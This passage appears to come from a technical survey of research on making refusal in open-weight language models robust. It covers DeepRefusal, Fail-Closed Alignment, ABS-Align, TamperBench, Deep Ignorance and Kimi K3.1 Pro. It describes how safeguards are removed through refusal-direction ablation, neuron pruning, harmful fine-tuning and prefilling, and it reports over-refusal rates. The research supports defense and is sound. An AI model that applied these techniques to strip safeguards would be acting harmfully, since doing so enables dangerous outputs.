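A more direct approach is to make the model practice refusing without its refusal direction. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, call their version DeepRefusal. They compute the direction r once, from the original chat model. Then they fine-tune the model on 2,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 examples meant to prevent needless refusals. During this training, random draws decide where to remove r:

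h′ = h − Q M (h · r) r.

Q is 1 with probability p for each layer, and M is 1 with probability p for each token position within a layer; otherwise they are 0. At the chosen setting, p = 0.5, r is missing from about a quarter of the places where it could appear. Because these places are random, the model has to learn to refuse in ways that don't depend on r. Some training examples also begin with the opening of a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal, which teaches the model to stop partway.

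After training, the team computed a new refusal direction for each model and removed it. The table shows the harmful compliance rates.

| Model | Original | Same examples, no ablation in training | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.5% | 77.7% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.4% | 80.6% | 36.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.9% | 77.4% | 0.0% |

In the middle column, more safety training on the same examples leaves refusal nearly as fragile as before, so the ablation during training must account for most of the improvement. Huang and colleagues did not make this comparison for their similar remedy, which switched off attention heads at random.

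Llama-2-7B shows a possible weakness of the method. The trained model answered none of the harmful requests with the original direction removed, but 36.9% with a newly computed direction removed. The training may have taught this model to rely on a second direction instead of spreading refusal more widely.

The compliance rate after removal of the new direction depends heavily on the amount of ablation during training. In this series of tests on Llama-3-8B, it was 73.5% with p = 0.3 and 3.3% with p = 0.5. At p = 0.3, r is missing from only 9% of places, so the model can probably still rely on it elsewhere. More ablation also made the model wrongly refuse more requests. On a set of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, it refused 20.0% with p = 0, 28.5% with p = 0.5 and 49.5% with p = 1.

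Xie and colleagues say their method, DeepRefusal, doesn't significantly increase needless refusals, but they give no rates for the original models. Compared with the same training without ablation, DeepRefusal led to more of these refusals in Llama-3-8B (29.0% versus 20.0%) and far fewer in Mistral-7B (8.5% versus 36.0%).

Llama-3-8B kept most of its general knowledge. Its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 63.6%, and its GSM8K score from 75.4% to 72.4%. Its conversation quality dropped more, from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10 on the benchmark MT-Bench. Training without ablation also lowered this score, to 6.3, so part of the loss comes from the fine-tuning itself.

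### Fail-Closed Alignment: removing each new direction in turn

If a model can move its refusals to a second direction, the obvious next step is to remove that one too. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, do this repeatedly. The name comes from engineering, where a system fails closed if a partial fault leads it to deny access. Their training repeats three steps ten times:

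1. Find a direction that makes the model refuse when added and comply when removed. An optimization procedure searches for it, starting from the average difference between activations.
2. Add it to a list of all the directions found so far.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests while every direction on the list is missing from all layers and token positions. On harmless requests, leave the activations alone and keep the model's predictions close to those of the original.

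The training minimizes

−log p(refusal | harmful request, directions removed) + KL(original ‖ trained),

where the second term applies only to harmless requests. The directions aren't at right angles to each other, so removing them one after another would not work. With r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8), for example, removing r₁ from the activation (1, 1) leaves (0, 1). Removing r₂ from that gives (−0.48, 0.36), which contains some of r₁ again. Coalson and Hong instead build a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular and span all the directions, and compute

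h′ = h − Q Qᵀ h.

They trained five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, then removed a refusal direction from four of them. They computed this direction in two ways, as the usual average difference and by optimization. They seem to have computed both afresh for each trained model, though this isn't explicit in the paper. They ran the same test on models trained with DeepRefusal. Each cell gives harmful compliance with the average-difference direction removed, then with the optimized one removed.

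| Model | Original | DeepRefusal | Fail-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66.5% / 63.5% | 1.0% / 2.5% | 1.5% / 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.0% / 93.0% | 16.0% / 37.5% | 0.0% / 17.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.0% / 93.0% | 0.0% / 22.0% | 0.0% / 1.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.0% / 44.0% | 9.0% / 6.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

Both methods help a great deal, and Fail-Closed holds up better in most cases. The DeepRefusal results don't match those first reported for the method, in which Llama-3-8B was almost immune and Llama-2-7B was still vulnerable. The two teams used different requests and evidently different procedures, since their rates for the original Llama-2-7B also differ by 24 points. A single figure for one model is therefore not very reliable.

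To check for backups, Coalson and Hong removed all ten training directions from Llama-3-8B at once. Harmful compliance rose only from 0% to 1%, compared with 97% in a model whose training had removed only the newest direction each time. The model can therefore refuse without these ten directions, but it had been trained to do exactly that. Removing a newly optimized direction, which resulted in 17% compliance, is a harder test. The last five of the ten directions were also barely active on harmful requests, so removing them changed little. The model probably survived the loss of about five working directions, not ten.

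The method also made jailbreak prompts less effective. Average harmful compliance across six kinds of jailbreak and all five models fell from 28.4% to 1.6%. General accuracy hardly changed, falling from 63.4% to 62.9% on average, and the MT-Bench score fell from 6.6 to 6.3.

The paper's figure of 88.5% compliance with harmless requests understates the trained models' over-refusal, because it averages ordinary instructions, which hardly any model refuses, with 50 requests worded to sound harmful. On those 50, the average refusal rate rose from 8% to 20%. Llama-2-7B was already overcautious, and its rate rose from 28% to 54%, while Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 6% to 4%.

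### Sturdy or only reluctant

A model that refuses almost everything will also refuse after losing a component, so over-refusal can look like robustness. Coalson and Hong tested a version of Llama-3-8B that was trained to recover from harmful openings, without ablation during training. It complied with 2% of harmful requests when the average-difference direction was removed and 16% when the optimized one was removed, about the same as the Fail-Closed model. But it refused 74% of the harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 8% for the Fail-Closed model.

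This may explain an apparent conflict with Xie and colleagues. Their Llama-3-8B also learned to recover from harmful openings, but it stayed fragile, with 77.7% compliance after its direction was removed. It refused only 20% of similar harmless requests, so it was much less likely to refuse to begin with.

A model that resists jailbreak prompts can still be vulnerable to the removal of a direction, so testing only with prompts can miss this weakness. Another version of Llama-3-8B was trained to withstand perturbations of its activations chosen to bring out harmful answers. It complied with only 2.0% of jailbreak prompts on average, but with 51.5% of plain requests after the average-difference direction was removed.

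### When removing refusal also damages the model

As Wei and colleagues did with Llama 2, Coalson and Hong removed safety-critical weights but spared those needed for ordinary requests. They tried many cutoffs and recorded the highest general accuracy remaining at each level of harmful compliance.

Three of the four original models reached at least 85% compliance with an accuracy loss of less than 8%. The Fail-Closed models passed 85% compliance only after accuracy had fallen by about 19%. Llama-3-8B was the most robust of the original models, reaching 88% compliance after a 13% accuracy loss. Its Fail-Closed version reached only 78%, even with a loss of nearly 25%.

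There are at least two possible reasons. One is redundancy. Suppose a model refuses as long as any of its refusal pathways works, and removing each pathway lowers its accuracy by 6%. If the model has three pathways, disabling refusal requires removing all three, which lowers accuracy by about 18%. The other possible reason is entanglement, meaning that refusal now uses weights that ordinary tasks also need, so removing refusal also damages performance on those tasks.

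Coalson and Hong interpret the result as redundancy, but they didn't test the cause, which could also be entanglement. The number of weights removed would help distinguish the two. Redundancy predicts that breaking refusal takes many more removals, while entanglement predicts that each removal does more damage. Their comparison reports accuracy and compliance, but not the number of weights removed.

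The loss of accuracy can work as a defense. Someone who removes a model's safeguards usually wants a capable model that complies, and here compliance comes with a large loss of capability. A drop of a quarter would take Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 61% to about 46%, or to 36% if the paper means percentage points. Guessing would score about 37.5% on these tests. The compliance rates also come from searching responses for refusal phrases, so some of the 78% counted as compliant may be nonsense, and the protection may be stronger than that figure suggests.

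Entangling refusal with general ability, so that the two share weights, would probably also make it harder for developers to correct a model that refuses too much.

### ABS-Align: pruning safety neurons during training

*Addition by Subtraction* (November 2026) applies the same idea to neurons. Its method, ABS-Align, first compares the model's activations on pairs of nearly identical prompts, only one of which is harmful. It ranks MLP neurons by how much their activations differ and marks the top ones in five rounds of 1% each.

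Training then starts with the highest-ranked fifth of these neurons switched off. The model is trained with DPO on 1,000 pairs of safe and harmful responses, plus 1,000 harmless examples. Every 200 steps, another fifth is switched off, until the model must refuse without any of them. After training, the developers switch the neurons back on. The neurons' weights stayed frozen throughout, so the finished model has its old safety neurons as well as whatever it learned to use in their absence.

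The researchers searched again for safety neurons in each trained model and pruned the ones they found. In a separate test, they removed a refusal direction. The table gives StrongREJECT harm scores before and after ABS-Align training. The pruning scores are based on the most harmful answer to each request over five rounds.

| Model | Neurons pruned | Direction removed | Harmless requests refused | MMLU change (points) |
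|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 2% → 4% | −1.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 5% → 1% | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 4% → 4% | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 3% → 1% | +0.7 |

The training never removed a refusal direction, yet the models became much less dependent on one. DeepRefusal removes only a refusal direction during training, but in the same paper's tests it made Llama-3-8B more resistant to neuron pruning, lowering its score after pruning from 0.81 to 0.25. Training a model to refuse without one kind of component evidently helps it refuse without other kinds.

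Controls on Gemma-2-2B separate the effect of pruning from that of further DPO. The original model scored 0.71 after its neurons were pruned (lower is better). Further DPO with no neurons switched off lowered this post-pruning score to 0.52, and the same training with random neurons switched off lowered it to 0.50. Switching off the safety neurons during training lowered it to 0.38 when done all at once and 0.23 when done gradually. More preference training helped somewhat on its own, but more than half of the drop to 0.23 came from switching off the safety neurons.

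However, low StrongREJECT scores after pruning are ambiguous because gibberish also scores low, so a model that pruning has broken looks as safe as one that still refuses. In their hardest test, the researchers pruned up to 15% of the neurons and measured scores of 0.25 to 0.39, but they didn't report the pruned models' general ability or how many responses were refusals. The results for removing a direction are easier to trust because doing so rarely damages a model.

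The low rates of needless refusal may partly reflect training on very similar requests, since the 100 test requests came from the same benchmark as 150 of the training examples. On the same test, the researchers measured a rate of 48% for DeepRefusal. Coalson and Hong found 30% for DeepRefusal on requests from that benchmark, so the exact rate depends on the test, but both rates are high.

ABS-Align works less well when the safety neurons are instead found by training simple classifiers on the activations. Pruning the neurons found this way produced scores of 0.79 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.89 in Qwen3-4B before ABS-Align training, and still produced scores of 0.37 and 0.44 afterward.

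### What the tests left out

All three methods hold up fairly well when someone removes a single direction found after training. None of the papers clearly reports what happens when someone finds several new directions in a trained model and removes them together. Xie and colleagues come closest. On their Llama-3-8B model, they tried directions constructed in three other ways, including sets of mutually orthogonal directions, and compliance stayed at or below 1.3%. But they don't say whether they removed the directions in a set one at a time or all at once. None of the three papers tested removing attention heads. Coalson and Hong also left out reasoning models, which they say may refuse through mechanisms that no single direction captures.

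A model that keeps refusing after ablation can still comply when its response is prefilled with a compliant opening. The Fail-Closed version of Llama-3-8B complied with 83.5% to 87.5% of prefilled requests. When the same model was trained with DeepRefusal but without the harmful openings, it complied with 83.7% of requests under prefilling and 0% after its refusal direction was removed. Including those openings in training reduced compliance under prefilling to 0.4%. Apparently, a model has to be trained against prefilling and ablation separately. ABS-Align didn't test prefilling, and no paper tested it in combination with removing a component.

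The largest omission is fine-tuning. The DeepRefusal and ABS-Align papers explicitly exclude it, and the Fail-Closed Alignment paper reports no test of it, although anyone who can remove a direction from an open-weight model can also fine-tune the model.

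## Tamper resistance of open-weight models

Training a model to keep refusing when certain directions or neurons are removed protects it against losing them, but anyone who has the weights can change them in any way they like. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives such deliberate changes, and most safeguards have little of it. In a comparison of 21 open-weight models, researchers got harmful answers from every model while preserving most of its general ability. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better, at least for some kinds of harm.

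A company that keeps its weights private can filter requests and responses, block malicious users, or withdraw a model that proves dangerous. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that none of these protections work once the weights are public, because users run the model on their own computers. The developer can't recall the copies, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights.

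Refusal training suppresses a capability, so the model refuses harmful requests but keeps the knowledge needed to answer them. Developers can instead leave the capability out, usually by removing material from the training data. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples or removing one direction can be enough to undo suppression, because the knowledge is still in the model. Adding a missing capability takes much more data, because the model has to learn it.

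### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues measured how much refusal was hiding in Llama 3 chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They define

dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy,

and the safety gap is this product after the removal of safeguards minus the product before it. The compliance rate comes from open-ended questions about biological weapons. Accuracy comes from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of related knowledge whose questions are harmless in themselves. The team removed the safeguards by fine-tuning or by projecting out the refusal direction.

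The intact models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, and the modified ones with up to 95%. Modification hardly changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest. At 95% compliance, the product of compliance and accuracy would be 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. At 5% compliance, it would be 0.03 and 0.04, so testing the intact models would barely reveal the difference in knowledge. The safety gap grows with size mainly because larger models have more knowledge that refusal hides.

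The increase is steeper after correction for guessing, from 40% of the possible above-chance accuracy in the smallest model to 80% in the largest.

The product is still a rough estimate, and the team acknowledges that it may overstate the danger. Choosing among four answers to a harmless question is easier than writing accurate instructions. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, a drop that didn't show up in multiple-choice accuracy. Removing the refusal direction had little effect on quality, but the team couldn't run that test on the largest model. The gap also widened with model size in the Qwen2.5 models, the only other family tested.

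### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench* to compare models under the same conditions. Their main experiment covers 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including base models, chat models and five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It uses nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless data, several forms of fine-tuning on harmful data, and disturbing the model's activations while it runs.

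For each model and kind of tampering, an automated search tried 40 configurations. The team then kept the most harmful version that was still capable:

maximize H(θ′) subject to U(θ′) ≥ 0.9 U(θ).

θ stands for the released weights and θ′ for the tampered model. H is the StrongREJECT harm score, from 0 to 1, and U is accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without the limit on lost accuracy, the search can select a broken model. In one case, fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen3-8B for maximum harm lowered its accuracy from 59% to 18%.

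Even with the limit, the worst-case harm score was above 0.74 in all 21 models. It was between 0.86 and 0.90 in the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on harmful examples combined with a jailbreak was the most damaging method in 14 of the models, but its average score of 0.84 was only slightly higher than the 0.81 and 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning. Disturbing the activations did much less damage in the larger of these models.

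Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. After harmful fine-tuning with LoRA, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen3 scored 0.86 with 32 billion parameters and 0.81 with 8 billion.

Taking the worst of many results favors configurations that scored high by chance. The accuracy limit is also imprecise, because the team used only 560 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model with 45% accuracy, the sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, nearly as large as the permitted loss of 4.5 points. Some of the selected models may therefore have lost more than a tenth of their ability. The harm scores are all so high that this probably doesn't change the main conclusion, but it makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

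### Base and chat models after tampering

*TamperBench* also compares base models with their post-trained versions. It avoids the floor problem by measuring how harmful each model becomes instead of how many refusals it loses.

The results go in opposite directions. In Qwen3, the post-trained models were generally less harmful after tampering than the base models at all four sizes tested. For the 4-billion-parameter pair, the average score over the malicious kinds of tampering was 0.76 with post-training and 0.84 without it, and the worst-case scores were 0.85 and 0.89. The tampered post-trained models still refused more often, but their harmful answers were also of lower quality. The pattern held when the team allowed a larger loss of accuracy.

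After tampering, the Llama 3 instruct models were usually more harmful than the base models, mostly at the smallest size and only slightly at 3 and 8 billion parameters. The base and instruct models refused about equally often, but the instruct models wrote better answers. The helpfulness from Llama's post-training seems to have survived tampering, while the refusal training gave almost no lasting protection.

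The harm score depends on both a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests and its competence at carrying them out, so a higher score after tampering doesn't necessarily mean that refusal was more fragile. For example, before any tampering, the instruct version of Mistral-7B scored 0.64 and the base version 0.31, a difference that Hossain and colleagues attribute mostly to the base model's poor instruction following.

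### Resistance claimed and resistance found

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards harder to remove. According to a review by Casper and others, cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but the best defenses lasted several hundred steps when other researchers tested them.

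One likely reason is that a defense trained against simulated tampering works best against tampering that resembles the simulation, and developers may test only a few settings. A search over 40 configurations is closer to what a determined person would do. Developers also use different benchmarks, so their results are hard to compare.

The five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct did poorly in this search. The CRL model, which was trained to disrupt its own harmful representations, had the same average score under malicious tampering as the undefended model, 0.85. CRL helped somewhat against fine-tuning on harmless data, lowering the average from 0.35 to 0.26. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which simulates harmful fine-tuning during training, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But the TAR model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only about 18% before any tampering, compared with 45% for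 the undefended model. Some of that loss came from ignoring the requested answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

The team also applied seven defenses to three models using the original papers' settings. Four left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended level in both chat models. Two others severely damaged the Llama models' general ability, and tampering still brought the average harm score to at least 0.70.

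Because the tampering methods had been tuned and the defenses had not, Hossain and colleagues also tuned two defenses. This didn't help against strong harmful fine-tuning, which still produced scores of at least 0.82. Against a much weaker version, with little training and only 2% harmful data, the tuned defense Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defenses may therefore help against accidental damage or careless tampering, but they don't stop someone who keeps trying.

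### Defenses against fine-tuning that fail against ablation

A defense against fine-tuning could still leave the refusal direction exposed. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, with five defenses applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

One of them, SEAM, shows why resistance might not carry over. It tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let g(harm) be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g(good) the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. SEAM's training lowers the cosine similarity between the two, so that they point in opposite directions. A fine-tuning step of size η then changes the weights by −η g(harm), and the loss on ordinary answers changes by about

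−η g(harm) · g(good).

This is positive when the dot product is negative, so learning to give harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. But projecting out the refusal direction doesn't follow the gradient of the loss, so this argument doesn't apply to it and it could still work.

Kuo and colleagues also propose a defense, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each step, it removes a refusal direction from a copy of the model, then adjusts the original so that the damaged copy becomes less likely to produce harmful answers. They tried ART alone and combined with two of the other defenses. The table shows harmful compliance after each kind of tampering.

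| Defense | After harmful fine-tuning | After removal of the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

The other two defenses, RepNoise and Booster, hardly helped against fine-tuning, with compliance at 75.8% and 71.8%. All five existing defenses lowered compliance after fine-tuning at least slightly, but all remained vulnerable to directional ablation. ART, by contrast, lowered compliance after ablation by 34 percentage points but did not change compliance after fine-tuning.

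Resistance to one kind of change therefore doesn't imply resistance to another. Combining TAR and ART gives some protection against both, but an attacker can pick whichever method works better, so the defense is only as good as its worse result against these two methods, 67%.

The exact rates are uncertain because the paper's main ablation tests counted a request as answered if *any* of 96 variants of the edit produced a response judged harmful. This criterion suits an attacker who can keep trying, but it also creates 96 chances for the automated judge to flag a response wrongly. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of responses and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one response to 62% of requests. Removing random directions 96 times would show how much this matters.

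When a single variant was chosen in advance using other requests, compliance on the BeaverTails benchmark was 58% for SEAM and only 6% for TAR. With all 96 variants, it was 73% for SEAM and 26% for TAR. The 26% is far below the 83% in the table, although the model, defense and benchmark are the same. The two experiments evidently used different training setups, so results for one defended model may not apply to another with the same name.

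TAR's better results also came with a loss of general ability. The defended model scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the original, so it kept only about half of the original's above-chance accuracy. Some of its apparent safety may come from a reduced ability to answer any question. ART raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11% in an otherwise undefended Gemma-3-1B, although it reduced them when combined with TAR.

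### Leaving the knowledge out

These defenses all try to control knowledge that the model already has. In *Deep Ignorance*, which first appeared in 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) instead tried to prevent a model from acquiring knowledge related to biological threats, again measured with WMDP-Bio. The test covers related but harmless biology, so the team could study the method without publishing anything dangerous.

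The researchers filtered the training data in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for about 6,000 terms that are common in papers on the topic and rare elsewhere. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the data, which was true of more than 90%.
2. A small language model, trained to recognize relevant documents, read the rest and decided which ones to remove. A paper on how pathogens cause disease might go, while a reminder to cover one's cough would stay.

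The classifier had to read so few documents that filtering added less than 1% to the computing cost of training.

The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data, and another on data filtered only by the list of terms, which removed 8 to 9% of the documents. For a third, the team also applied the classifier, but only in the last phase of training, on the final 50 billion tokens. The models were otherwise the same, so differences between them should come from the data.

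Both filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on WMDP-Bio. When they had to judge possible answers without seeing them listed as options, they did no better than chance. The paper reports no loss of unrelated abilities, though a blog post with the same title, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, mentions a slight drop in MMLU for the model with the stricter filter. (EleutherAI is the research group that ran the project with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.)

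### Ten thousand steps of retraining

To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the missing topic, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The WMDP-Bio questions come from the same kind of papers, which should make the test harder for the filtered models. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's.

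The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when a forbidden topic comes up. A model with this defense returned to the unfiltered model's score after only a little fine-tuning. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the defense, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores. The researchers conclude that filtering is more than ten times as resistant to tampering as earlier post-training defenses.

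The filtered models had no instruction tuning, so their resistance comes entirely from pretraining. This fits the view that fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities a model already has.

Still, 300 million tokens is less than 0.06% of the models' training data, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 10,000 steps could easily run more. They expect good data to be harder to get than compute. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. But nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need, so EleutherAI describes the models as tamper-*resistant*, not tamper-*robust*, and hopes this is enough against people with little data.

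### What filtering doesn't prevent

Filtered models can still use information that is in their prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore make up for some of its missing knowledge.

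Circuit breaking did help here, because it disrupts the model's use of the topic wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than models with either method alone. But no version withstood fine-tuning when the abstract was also in the prompt.

Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for behavior. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from Safety Pretraining, the project behind the six SmolLM2 versions. Those trained without toxic and other harmful text were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to be toxic or compliant without precise information, whereas scientific facts come from a small share of documents that a filter can remove. If they are right, filtering can limit the harm a model can do when it stops refusing, but it can't make the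 refusals harder to remove.

The evidence is also limited to small models, one subject and multiple-choice questions. A larger model might infer some of the missing facts from related fields.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied a similar idea to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to publish the weights. Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, so their effect can be measured.

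In the test, each model had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The version without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of tasks and the released version on 81.0%. The earlier Kimi K3 had succeeded on 33.3%.

The removal roughly doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0% of tasks, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). It was therefore much less effective than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

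Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot AI removed security data from the model's mid-training and reinforcement learning. The model may still be able to hack for two reasons. First, Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of K3, so whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original pretraining would have remained. Second, hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A model that can find a bug in order to fix it already has much of what it needs to exploit the bug. According to Maier, Moonshot says the hacking ability grew out of broad training without anyone aiming for it.

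Moonshot's stated goal was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test, the released model scored below DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, at 85.7%, so the cuts don't keep this level of ability from anyone who can download V4.1-Flash.

Open-weight models can be very capable. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, compared the two models on three simulated networks built for testing cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 is a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match it on these networks, although neither model completed the hardest one.

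Refusal may never have been much of an obstacle to this use of Kimi models. In a joint British and American evaluation of the earlier K3, published by NIST, the US standards agency, the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks, even with no components removed.
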